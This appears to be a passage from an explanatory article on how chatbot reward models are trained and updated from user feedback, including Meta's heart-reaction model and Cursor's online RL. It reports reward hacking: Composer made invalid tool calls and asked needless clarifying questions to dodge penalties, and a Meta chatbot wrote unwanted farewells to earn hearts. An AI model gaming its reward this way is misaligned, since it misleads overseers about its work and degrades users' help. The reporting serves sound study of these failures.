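Users change too. A new feature such as image generation brings new requests, and people may try harder tasks once a chatbot improves. The meaning of a click can also change. If a company makes the heart button easier to find, hearts will become more common even if the responses stay the same. Developers can correct a uniform increase by rescaling the predicted odds, as they do after oversampling, but they need new labels if people start to prefer different responses.

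Some methods adjust the reward model during training without new labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the current policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm uses that group to improve the reward model, then trains the policy with the improved model's scores. This can help the reward model adapt as the chatbot's writing changes, but it can't detect a change in what users want, because no user judges the new responses.

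### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In early 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were already retraining their reward models on fresh judgements. They trained the best policy they could, then had crowdworkers talk to it and choose between two responses at each turn. Roughly every week, they added the new choices to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on all the data. The reward models had been least reliable at high scores, where they had few examples, and better policies supplied more high-scoring examples.

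A reward model trained on all the data correctly predicted 74% of choices between responses from the earliest models, 70% of choices between responses that an early reward model had helped select, and 67% of choices between responses from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good responses being harder to tell apart. Accuracy can therefore fall as a chatbot improves, even when the reward model's training data is up to date.

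To test whether newer data helped, the team trained two policies using equal amounts of comparison data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Dataset size can't explain this preference, but the mixed data was more varied as well as more recent, and either difference could have helped.

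Meta worked at a similar pace on Llama 2 in 2023. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the company collected new choices from crowdworkers about weekly and kept 1.5 million public comparisons in the training mix throughout. In both projects, paid workers rather than customers chose between responses.

### Monthly batches at Meta

Meta applied the same method to its AI characters, a product with millions of users. It deployed eight versions of the chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025. For each update, engineers retrained the preference models on both the earlier annotations and the latest ones. They also used recent user conversations to rebuild the set of high-scoring responses that the next chatbot would learn to imitate.

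To measure how well the preference models handled later data, Nie and colleagues trained four models, each on all the annotations available by a certain date, and tested them on four batches. The table shows their accuracy on "static" annotations, in which people read a logged conversation and chose between responses to its last message, so guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
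|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's score fell from 72.5% to 57.2% on the October batch, dated only 25 days later, and was about the same on the December batch. Gradual change would have caused a steady decline, so each batch probably had its own peculiarities, such as the chatbot versions that wrote the responses or the annotators who judged them. A model trained on part of a batch can learn these peculiarities and do well on the rest of that batch. The drop may therefore overstate how much users or the chatbot changed in those 25 days.

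The result is still poor. In Meta's separate study of annotator agreement, a model with no training on the annotations scored 59% when measured against individual annotators' opinions. The test pairs were different, but the comparison suggests the September model had lost most of its advantage.

The models did worse on "interactive" annotations, which came from annotators' own chats with a character. The September model was 60.8% accurate on its own batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three, about the same as guessing. Nie and colleagues attribute this to how live conversations change. An annotator's next message depends on the chatbot's last one, so a new chatbot leads to different conversations.

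Retraining on all the data restored accuracy. The December model scored 74.2% on the static December batch and 66.9% on the interactive one. It also scored 74.2% on the static September batch, slightly above the September model's result, so retraining had not made it less accurate on the older preferences. One reason is that its training data still included them. Nie and colleagues also credit keeping the annotation guidelines almost unchanged, which prevented old and new labels from contradicting each other.

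All these labels came from annotators, not users' clicks, so the results don't show how quickly a model that predicts hearts or thumbs-up would lose accuracy. They also don't separate the effects of changes in the chatbot from those of changes in users' requests. A company could separate the two by having the old chatbot answer new prompts and the new chatbot answer old ones, then asking annotators to judge both sets.

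### Prompts from recent conversations

Meta also tested whether the chatbot itself should train on recent conversations. Engineers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same version, one on prompts from conversations with the latest chatbot and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth.

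Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Recent prompts therefore mainly increased how much active users engaged and had a much smaller effect on how regularly users engaged. The test compared prompts, so it supports training on fresh conversations but doesn't measure the value of fresh labels.

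Old prompts do harm even when the chatbot writes new responses to them. Each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, including an earlier chatbot's messages, and language models tend to copy the style of earlier messages. Nie and colleagues demonstrated this by removing all emojis from the text they gave the reward model, so that it couldn't reward them. The chatbot's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

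Conversations from the current chatbot or a very recent version are called near-policy data. They contain the chatbot's current habits and mistakes, which are the ones to correct in training. However, they only approximate live conversation. Meta kept the earlier messages fixed and trained only the final response, so training never included a user's reply to the new response.

### Updating after every 64 choices

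Developers can also update the reward model a little at a time instead of waiting for a large batch. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the two responses whose comparison should be most informative and asks for a choice between them.
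3. It adjusts the reward model slightly to fit the 64 choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. It adjusts the policy slightly towards responses the updated reward model prefers, using pairs from the same prompts and from 64 new ones.
5. The updated policy answers the next 64 prompts.

To choose an informative comparison, the algorithm estimates how uncertain the reward model is. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the large network that processes the text. Each small network starts with different random weights and estimates the probability that one response will beat the other. These probabilities tend to be similar for comparisons like those in the training data and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The algorithm picks the pair of responses for which the 100 probabilities vary most.

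Measuring how much the networks disagree distinguishes an even contest from a lack of knowledge. If three networks each give response A a 50% chance, they all rate the two responses about equally good, and another choice would add little information. If they give it 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but a choice would help show which network's prediction is right. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral".

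Earlier algorithms that updated the policy continuously tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal for a response Y compared with another response Y′:

$$\text{signal} = P(Y \text{ preferred to } Y') - \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write Y, and a negative one makes it less likely. Without ε, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If ε were 0.05, they would get +0.25 and −0.15. Adding ε slightly favours whatever the policy has just written, which may help because lowering the probability of a bad response doesn't specify what the policy should write instead. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to an average of its recent versions.

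With fewer than 20,000 choices, or about 300 updates, the algorithm matched a conventional method that used 200,000. The conventional method collected all its choices on the original policy's responses, trained a reward model once, and then trained the policy. Continuous updates without a reward model did not produce competitive results.

The researchers measured the tenfold saving, but the paper also projects a thousandfold saving, in which the new algorithm would need one million choices to match the old one's results with one billion. The experiments used at most about 200,000 choices, so the researchers fitted a curve to each method's results and extended it. Starting from a tenfold saving at 20,000 choices, the projection implies that each time the new algorithm's choices increase tenfold, the old algorithm's must increase about 150-fold to match it. If they had to increase only 63-fold,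 the saving at one million choices would be about 230-fold. A small error in the fitted curves could therefore change the projection greatly.

A simulator, rather than people, made all of these choices. It is a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Simulated choices are common in this research because they are cheap to repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies the cycle of collecting labels and retraining, also uses a large reward model in place of human labellers.

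The simulator is easier to learn from than real users because it labels every comparison immediately, its preferences never change, and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula that the new reward model also assumes. The simulator also scored the final results, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have looked like an improvement. The experiment is good evidence that frequent updates and well-chosen comparisons can reduce the number of labels needed, but the reduction with real users could be much smaller.

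### Products that retrain within hours

The clearest public examples of fast updating come from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that the company could deploy a new version and collect the data for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours.

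Tab doesn't need a separate reward model, because the programmer's response to each suggestion supplies the reward. In a simplified version of Cursor's formula, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

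A chatbot company can't easily copy this because chatbot users rate very few messages. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and every suggestion it shows gets a label within moments.

Cursor's Composer is closer to a chatbot, since programmers give it instructions and it edits their code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The system collects billions of tokens from interactions with users, turns the users' behaviour into rewards, and updates the model's weights. If the new version passes automated tests, Cursor deploys it. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

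Frequent updates did not prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward without doing better work. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

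Both problems came from the rules for calculating the reward, so newer data would not have fixed them. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with a benchmark, because people who need working code will complain. This argument is weaker for a general chatbot, whose users may enjoy a flattering answer and never complain.

Other companies are trying to sell fast updating as a service. The trade publication MediaPost reported in 2026 that the startup Trajectory retrains its customers' models weekly, using evidence such as retries and edits, and aims to retrain them hourly.

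### Choosing how often to update

Fast updating keeps the training data close to the current chatbot and can take less computation. If a company retrains a reward model from scratch on all its data after each of ten equal batches, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55, batches in total. If it updates the model on just the new batch each time, it processes ten. Asghari and colleagues adopted small updates partly because frequent retraining from scratch became too expensive. But fast updating in a live product also requires software that can turn users' behaviour into rewards and deploy new versions within hours. For a company with little traffic, that software may cost more than it saves.

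Mistakes are easier to undo in a batch system. If engineers find that a group of labels was false, they can delete those labels and retrain. With a continuously updated system, they can restore a copy saved before the bad labels arrived, but they lose everything the system learned afterwards. Keeping the later data doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bad labels had already changed which responses users saw and rated.

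Slow updating also leaves time for human checks. Meta deployed a new model only after automated tests and a review by red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. It then ran week-long A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic for each version, and through these it found that its twelfth version had reduced engagement depth. A company that updates every five hours would release 33 versions in a week. It would have to rely on automated tests to check each one, and these mostly catch problems that someone has already thought to test for.

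Small losses can also build up unnoticed. If each update made a chatbot 0.1% worse on some measure, comparing it with the previous version would probably not reveal the loss, but after 33 updates the total would be about 3%. A company can guard against this by keeping some users on an older version and comparing each new version with it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues for continual updating on the grounds that a system which receives rewards after deployment but waits for people to decide when to update it will permanently perform worse than it could. The argument is strong for code suggestions, where feedback is plentiful and a bad suggestion distracts the user only briefly, but weaker for general chatbots, whose rewards are only estimates of what users want. Frequent updates spread errors in those estimates sooner and leave less time to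 catch dishonest ratings.

A company can also update the two models on different schedules. It could retrain the reward model every day and release a new chatbot once a month, after full testing. The reward model would keep up with changes in users and their requests, but it would still have little data on the kinds of responses the next chatbot will write.

### What exploration costs users

Developers can learn whether users like a new kind of response only if the chatbot writes it for someone. Trying out new responses is called *exploration*. Most systems that collect feedback during training rely on randomness in the chatbot's output to produce them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) points out that this method may never find the best response if the chatbot almost never writes it. Training makes the problem worse by reducing the variety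 of the chatbot's responses. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by giving crowdworkers several versions of the chatbot at once.

Another approach is to add a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar responses. In Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the bonus depends on how many similar comparisons the system has already seen. In the simplest case, where a type of comparison has nothing in common with any other, the bonus after *n* comparisons is proportional to

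$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda+n}}$$

where λ is a constant. If λ is 1, the bonus is half its initial size after 3 comparisons and a tenth after 99. The chatbot therefore tries an unfamiliar kind of response a few times and loses the incentive once the evidence is in.

Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, one popular exploration bonus does not change which policies are best. With some other penalties, it discourages exploration by favouring responses that the reference model already writes often. Their corrected bonus favours responses that the reference model rarely writes.

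Exploration means that some users get worse responses so that later ones can get better ones. Zhang and colleagues measure the loss as "preference regret". In each round *t*, they compare the chatbot's response, *yₜ*, and the best policy's response, *y\**, with the same alternative, *y′ₜ*:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[P(y^* \text{ preferred to } y'_t) - P(y_t \text{ preferred to } y'_t)\big]$$

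If the best response would beat the alternative 70% of the time and the chatbot's response beats it 60% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.1. Over 1,000 such rounds, the chatbot wins about 100 fewer comparisons than the best policy would.

On this measure, exploration can easily be worthwhile. Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a day and tries experimental responses in 10,000 of them. If this lowers the share of satisfied users in that group by 5 percentage points, 500 more users are dissatisfied. But if the company learns enough to raise satisfaction by 0.1 percentage points for everyone, 1,000 more users are satisfied every day from then on.

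Preference regret counts only how often a response loses, so a dull poem can count the same as advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine. It also leaves out the time a user spends reading a second response. And the most informative pair of responses may not include the best one available. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm would show a user the pair, out of 16 responses, on which the 100 networks' predictions differed most, even if a third response was clearly better. A company could limit the harm by checking responses for safety before showing them and by not experimenting in conversations about medicine or other subjects where mistakes are serious.

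Meta's annotation process shifted much of this burden from users to paid workers, who could judge an unusual response without any user having to rely on it. Nie and colleagues created alternatives for the annotators to compare by drawing responses from a pool of models or having a model rewrite responses according to experts' instructions.

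## Using the reward model to choose and train responses

Developers can use a reward model to decide whether to release a new chatbot, pick the best of several responses while a user waits, build training data, or provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Each use optimizes the scores more strongly than the one before. A scoring error that does little harm when a company compares finished chatbots can become part of a chatbot's regular behavior when the chatbot is trained to score well.

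### Screening a new version

Before users see a new chatbot, a company can have it answer a fixed set of prompts and average the reward model's scores. Han and colleagues tested this with P[Love], their model of heart reactions. Ten versions of Meta's chatbot answered the same 10,000 user prompts, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions the versions had produced in A/B tests.

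A company could therefore block a version that is likely to earn fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend also checking helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because P[Love] mainly measures positive tone. They did not train any of the ten versions to score well on P[Love], so the result doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

### Choosing a response while the user waits

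*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of best-of-N sampling on the Chai app, where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. The test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels. This model was far weaker than current chatbots, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

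The researchers took their labels from users' behaviour instead of paying annotators. When a conversation ended, they labelled the last response or last few bad and the earlier ones good. With a cut-off of two, a conversation with ten responses gave eight good labels and two bad ones. They also labelled a response bad if the user asked the chatbot to regenerate it. These labels are crude. If a user stops chatting because it is bedtime, for example, a cut-off of two labels the last two responses bad even if they were good. But the labels are plentiful. Chai Research, the company behind the app, reported serving over 70 million responses a day. Users regenerated about 20% of them and gave star ratings to only 1%.

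For each user message, the chatbot generated four responses, and a small reward model with 124 million parameters chose the best one. The chatbot's weights never changed.

To measure retention, the team randomly assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000. Each group used the chatbot for 30 days, either with one of three reward models or with none. The table shows the changes compared with the group that had no reward model.

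| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The margins of error on the retention figures were about 4.5 points each, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. It is possibly because the continuation label treats anything that draws a reply as a success, including provocation, as Pang and colleagues found with BlenderBot. A request to regenerate, by contrast, is a complaint about a particular response.

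These are relative changes. A 30% increase could mean that the share of users active on day 30 rose from 10% to 13%, or from 2% to 2.6%.

The team also trained reward models on star ratings from one to four. Models that predicted whether a response would get at least two stars or at least three lengthened conversations by 9% and 10%, respectively. A model that predicted four stars had no clear effect. Avoiding bad responses evidently mattered more than finding the best ones. Current chatbots write fewer bad responses, so they would probably gain less from this method.

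Sampling 16 responses instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% but quadrupled the cost of generating text. When the team added an artificial delay, each second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. The team kept sampling four responses.

Best-of-N sampling limits how far the chatbot's behaviour can move. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a bound on the KL divergence between the chosen responses and the policy's ordinary ones:

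$$\text{KL} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The limit on this distance is 0.64 for four responses and 1.84 for sixteen, however inaccurate the reward model is. But Wahi warns that a short distance doesn't guarantee safety, because the policy may already produce responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's responses contain needless flattery, and the reward model always scores those responses higher. The chance that at least one of four responses contains needless flattery is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so best-of-four sampling would more than triple the share of flattering responses that users see, without any training.

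### Building training data by rejection sampling

Best-of-N sampling requires a deployed chatbot to generate several responses to every message. Rejection sampling generates the extra responses during training instead, so that the policy learns to write the better response on its first attempt.

For each new version of Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues collected prompts from recent conversations. They chose a suitable model for each prompt, generated several responses and scored them. They added the highest-scoring response to the training set if its score reached a threshold. With a threshold of 2, if the responses to a prompt scored 1.2, 2.6 and 3.1, they would add the one that scored 3.1. If the responses scored 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8, they would add none. They then trained the policy to imitate the accepted responses.

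Some of those responses came from models with 405 billion parameters, while the deployed chatbot had 70 billion. Part of any improvement may therefore come from copying a larger model rather than from using the reward model to choose responses.

A single threshold is also a problem because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts. Meta's preference model gave lower scores to responses in long conversations, so a single threshold would tend to exclude good responses there.

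To catch superficial preferences, Meta's engineers compared accepted and rejected responses for length, lists, emojis and stock phrases. If the accepted responses contain far more emojis, for example, the next chatbot will probably use more of them.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues tried models of five user signals but used only two, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these only in rejection sampling, as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. One reason was that a policy could learn to exploit the four biases described earlier, such as users' habit of giving praise at the end of a conversation.

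The chatbot's twelfth version failed in its A/B test, where engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. On prompts from user conversations, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with win rates of 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a very high win rate as a warning, and aim for about 60% while staying below 65%.

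This failure is weak evidence against user signals in particular, because the main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices. But if that model could fail under strong optimization, it made sense to use the noisier models trained on user signals where optimization was weaker, as in rejection sampling. There, a biased score can only affect which of a few existing responses the policy imitates, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps writing new responses and moving towards those that score well.

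The protection is only partial because Meta repeats rejection sampling for every version. If each round made needless flattery 20% more common, eight rounds would more than quadruple it.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues used a user signal model, P[Love], in reinforcement learning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with P[Love] and two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' choices.

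Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model used instructions and reasoning problems from annotators and users, the safety model used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] used a separate set of users' prompts. Training used best-of-four sampling and a KL penalty. A run had about 10,000 steps of 128 examples and took one to two days on 256 H100 processors.

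The team trained three chatbots with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on Love (0, 0.1 and 0.3). They then randomly assigned users to the chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
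| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because adding 10 to every Bradley–Terry score would change no predictions but would shrink the larger loss to about 2%, so the differences in points are more informative. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's response to the most heavily trained chatbot's about 56% of the time. For the gap of 0.07, the figure is about 52%.

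Only about 100 in every 100,000 messages received a heart before the increase, so a 28% rise adds about 28 more. That is a poor trade for slightly less helpful responses overall if the extra hearts reflect only the users who gave them. The trade looks better if each extra heart represents many pleased users who never react, but the experiment didn't measure that.

Responses changed most clearly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. The gains were largest in emotional conversations, such as role-play and companionship.

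### How the chatbot learned to say "bye"

In P[Love]'s training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so P[Love] learned that farewells predict hearts. Reinforcement learning then taught the policy to write farewells, including in conversations the user did not want to end.

The chatbot with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, including in one conversation where a user typed gibberish several times. Han and colleagues also give an example of a high-scoring reply that answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Both chatbots trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

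Most of the extra hearts probably came from other changes, such as the warmer tone, rather than from the extra farewells. Per 100,000 messages, the most heavily trained chatbot wrote "bye" in about 2,080 more messages than the original and received 28 more hearts. If each added farewell was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, the added farewells would account for only about two of the 28. Unwanted farewells may have earned even fewer.

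Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes only at the higher Love weight, and they considered the chatbot with the lower weight a healthy balance. But that chatbot had about 60% of the higher-weight chatbot's increase in "bye" and only about a third of its increase in hearts. Lowering the weight made the problem less visible without reducing it in proportion.

A company that looked only at hearts, whether real or predicted by P[Love], would have missed all of this and seen a success. The two chatbots' average P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, fairly close to the actual increases in hearts.

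### Weighted sums and constraints

A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. Suppose a traveller asks how to get a refund for a cancelled flight. Response A explains the steps. Response B gives one vague suggestion, wishes the traveller a wonderful day and says goodbye. On scales from 0 to 1, A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for Love, while B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Both are safe, so safety can be left out:

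$$\text{total} = 0.7 \times \text{helpfulness} + w \times \text{Love}$$

The table shows the totals for two values of *w*, and for a rule that counts Love only if helpfulness is at least 0.7.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.45 | A |
| *w* = 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.65 | B |
| *w* = 0.3, Love counts only if helpfulness ≥ 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.35 | A |

At a weight of 0.3, a full point of Love makes up for losing 0.43 points of helpfulness. At 0.1 it makes up for only 0.14 points, but the policy can still increase its reward by giving up a little helpfulness for a lot of Love. Under the last rule, B gets no credit for its goodbye, however large the weight. If the traveller had said thanks and goodnight, a warm goodbye would be helpful and would get full credit.

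Han and colleagues suggest a constraint of this kind as future work. Their training was even more permissive than the weighted sum in the example, because each reward model had its own set of prompts and P[Love] alone scored the responses to prompts in its set. On such a prompt, B would have beaten A by 1.0 to 0.2. Training on the helpfulness prompts could counteract this only indirectly, by changing the policy's general behaviour. To apply the constraint, the team would have to score the same response with both models.

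*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an AI agent, provides some evidence that this works in another setting. It reports that the agent stopped exploiting rewards for good behaviour once those rewards depended on a correct answer. It also warns that if almost every answer fails the test, the agent never receives the extra reward and can't learn from it. A chatbot's replies also have no answer key for helpfulness, so the test would itself rely on a reward model, which the policy could learn to exploit.

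Training could still lower the policy's helpfulness to the threshold, because a response that scores 0.71 for helpfulness and 1.0 for Love would beat one that scores 0.9 and 0.2. The same threshold would also be strict for some prompts and lax for others, as in rejection sampling. A developer could instead require each response to be at least as helpful as the original chatbot's response to the same prompt.

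Other methods constrain an average. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. The weight on harmfulness rises when the average exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. But individual responses can still fail when the average is acceptable. If average helpfulness had to be at least 0.7, nine responses at 0.8 and one useless goodbye at 0 would pass, with an average of 0.72.

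### Learning from replies without a reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on users' replies. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to find dissatisfied replies in WildChat, summarise what each user had wanted, and write a new response to fit that summary. Each preference pair consisted of the new response, treated as preferred, and the one that had disappointed the user. The researchers collected 20,281 examples, trained small models to imitate the preferred responses, and then applied DPO to the pairs.

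After training with user feedback, the win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Most of this gain didn't depend on users, since the same model reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on pairs in which GPT-4 wrote both responses and chose the better one. Llama 3 also scored 2 points higher with user feedback than with the GPT-4 pairs, while Qwen 2 scored about 1 point lower. The two datasets had different prompts, so even these small differences may not come from the feedback.

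A newer method needs neither preference pairs nor a stronger model to write better responses. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the policy the user's next message as a hint and check how this changes the probability of each token in its earlier response. The training signal for a token is

$$A = \ln\frac{P(\text{token, given the user's next message})}{P(\text{token, without it})}$$

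Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the chatbot adds an explanation, and the user objects. If the objection lowers the probability of the explanation's first word from 40% to 10%, the signal is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, and training makes that word less likely. If the objection raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 80%, the signal is +0.47. The method can therefore correct part of a response without penalising the rest, which a single thumbs-down can't do.

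The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

This approach depends on the user being right. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises the satisfaction of the user who wrote the reply. A mistaken correction or a complaint about a justified refusal would push the policy in the wrong direction, and there is no separate score for safety or accuracy to correct this.

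A method that relies on users' replies also can't learn from a conversation that ends after one response. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of their 20,000 available conversations because those had no follow-up message. A reward model trained on the other conversations could have scored the omitted responses. It could also have screened new versions of the chatbot or chosen among several responses, which users' replies can't do because users reply only to text they have seen.

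Even methods that learn from replies may need a reward model to remove bad examples. Jin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on its own responses, rewritten to address users' complaints. When they used reward models to discard poor examples, the chatbot gained 23.4 points on a test based on WildChat users and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. Without this filtering, it gained only 2.5 and 3.3 points.

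## Testing whether a new reward model is better

A new reward model can be better than the old one in three ways. It can predict feedback more accurately on conversations it hasn't seen, rank versions of the chatbot more like users would, or produce a better chatbot when developers train on it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. P[Love], Meta's model for predicting heart reactions, did well at prediction and ranking, but training on it also taught the chatbot to say goodbye when it didn't need to.

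### Predicting held-out feedback

Developers test a reward model's predictions on labelled conversations held out of training. If one message from a conversation is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the model can score well by memorizing the user's mood. Testing only on later conversations, as Han and colleagues did with P[Love], avoids this.

When the labels are choices between two responses, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. For single reactions, it is AUROC, which pairs every response that received the reaction with every response that didn't and measures the share of pairs in which the response with the reaction scores higher. Suppose two responses with hearts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without hearts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The response with a heart scores higher in five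 of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common the reaction is, so developers can add more responses with hearts to the test set without distorting the result. This is useful because a random sample of 5,000 responses would contain only about five with hearts. Calculating AUROC separately for each kind of conversation would also stop a model from scoring well just by recognising where people send hearts. The model in the earlier example, which only distinguished companionship from coding, would then score 0.5, the same as guessing. Neither measure tests calibration, which matters when developers use the scores as probabilities.

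Noisy labels can hide a real improvement. In the experiment with three annotators per pair, Nie and colleagues found that training on unanimous pairs raised accuracy by 4 points on unanimous test pairs, but by only 0.01 points against individual annotators' opinions.

Disagreement explains part of the difference. If annotators disagree about half of all pairs, and any model is right about those half the time, a 4-point gain on the other pairs becomes a 2-point gain overall. Chance probably explains some of the rest. The six models that Nie and colleagues trained in this experiment gained between 3.8 and 5.8 points on the unanimous pairs, but their results on single opinions ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 2.4. With 1,000 test pairs, chance can shift a measured accuracy of 60% by 3 points in either direction.

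Unanimous pairs are also the easy ones. A reward model that chooses among four similar responses must judge close cases correctly, and this test leaves most of them out. Scoring the model against the majority opinion on every pair would include them.

### Ranking versions of the chatbot

A reward model can be unreliable on single responses and still rank chatbots well, because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, although errors that favour one chatbot's style do not.

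In Han and colleagues' backtest on ten chatbot versions, average P[Love] scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in live heart reactions. If the ten versions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99, so a strong relationship is likely. But successive versions of a chatbot share much of their training, so they may provide less evidence than ten unrelated chatbots. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their published chart, which makes it hard to check how much one or two extreme versions contributed to the correlation.

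Even with a true correlation of 0.95, predictions can't reliably rank versions with similar predicted results. Suppose the versions' changes in heart reactions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Predictions would then typically miss by about 3 points, and if the predictions for two versions differed by 3 points, the predicted order would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

The backtest also didn't include any chatbots trained to earn a high P[Love] score. The only evidence on how well P[Love] ranks such chatbots comes from the three versions with Love weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. P[Love] put them in the right order, but a random guess would do so one time in six.

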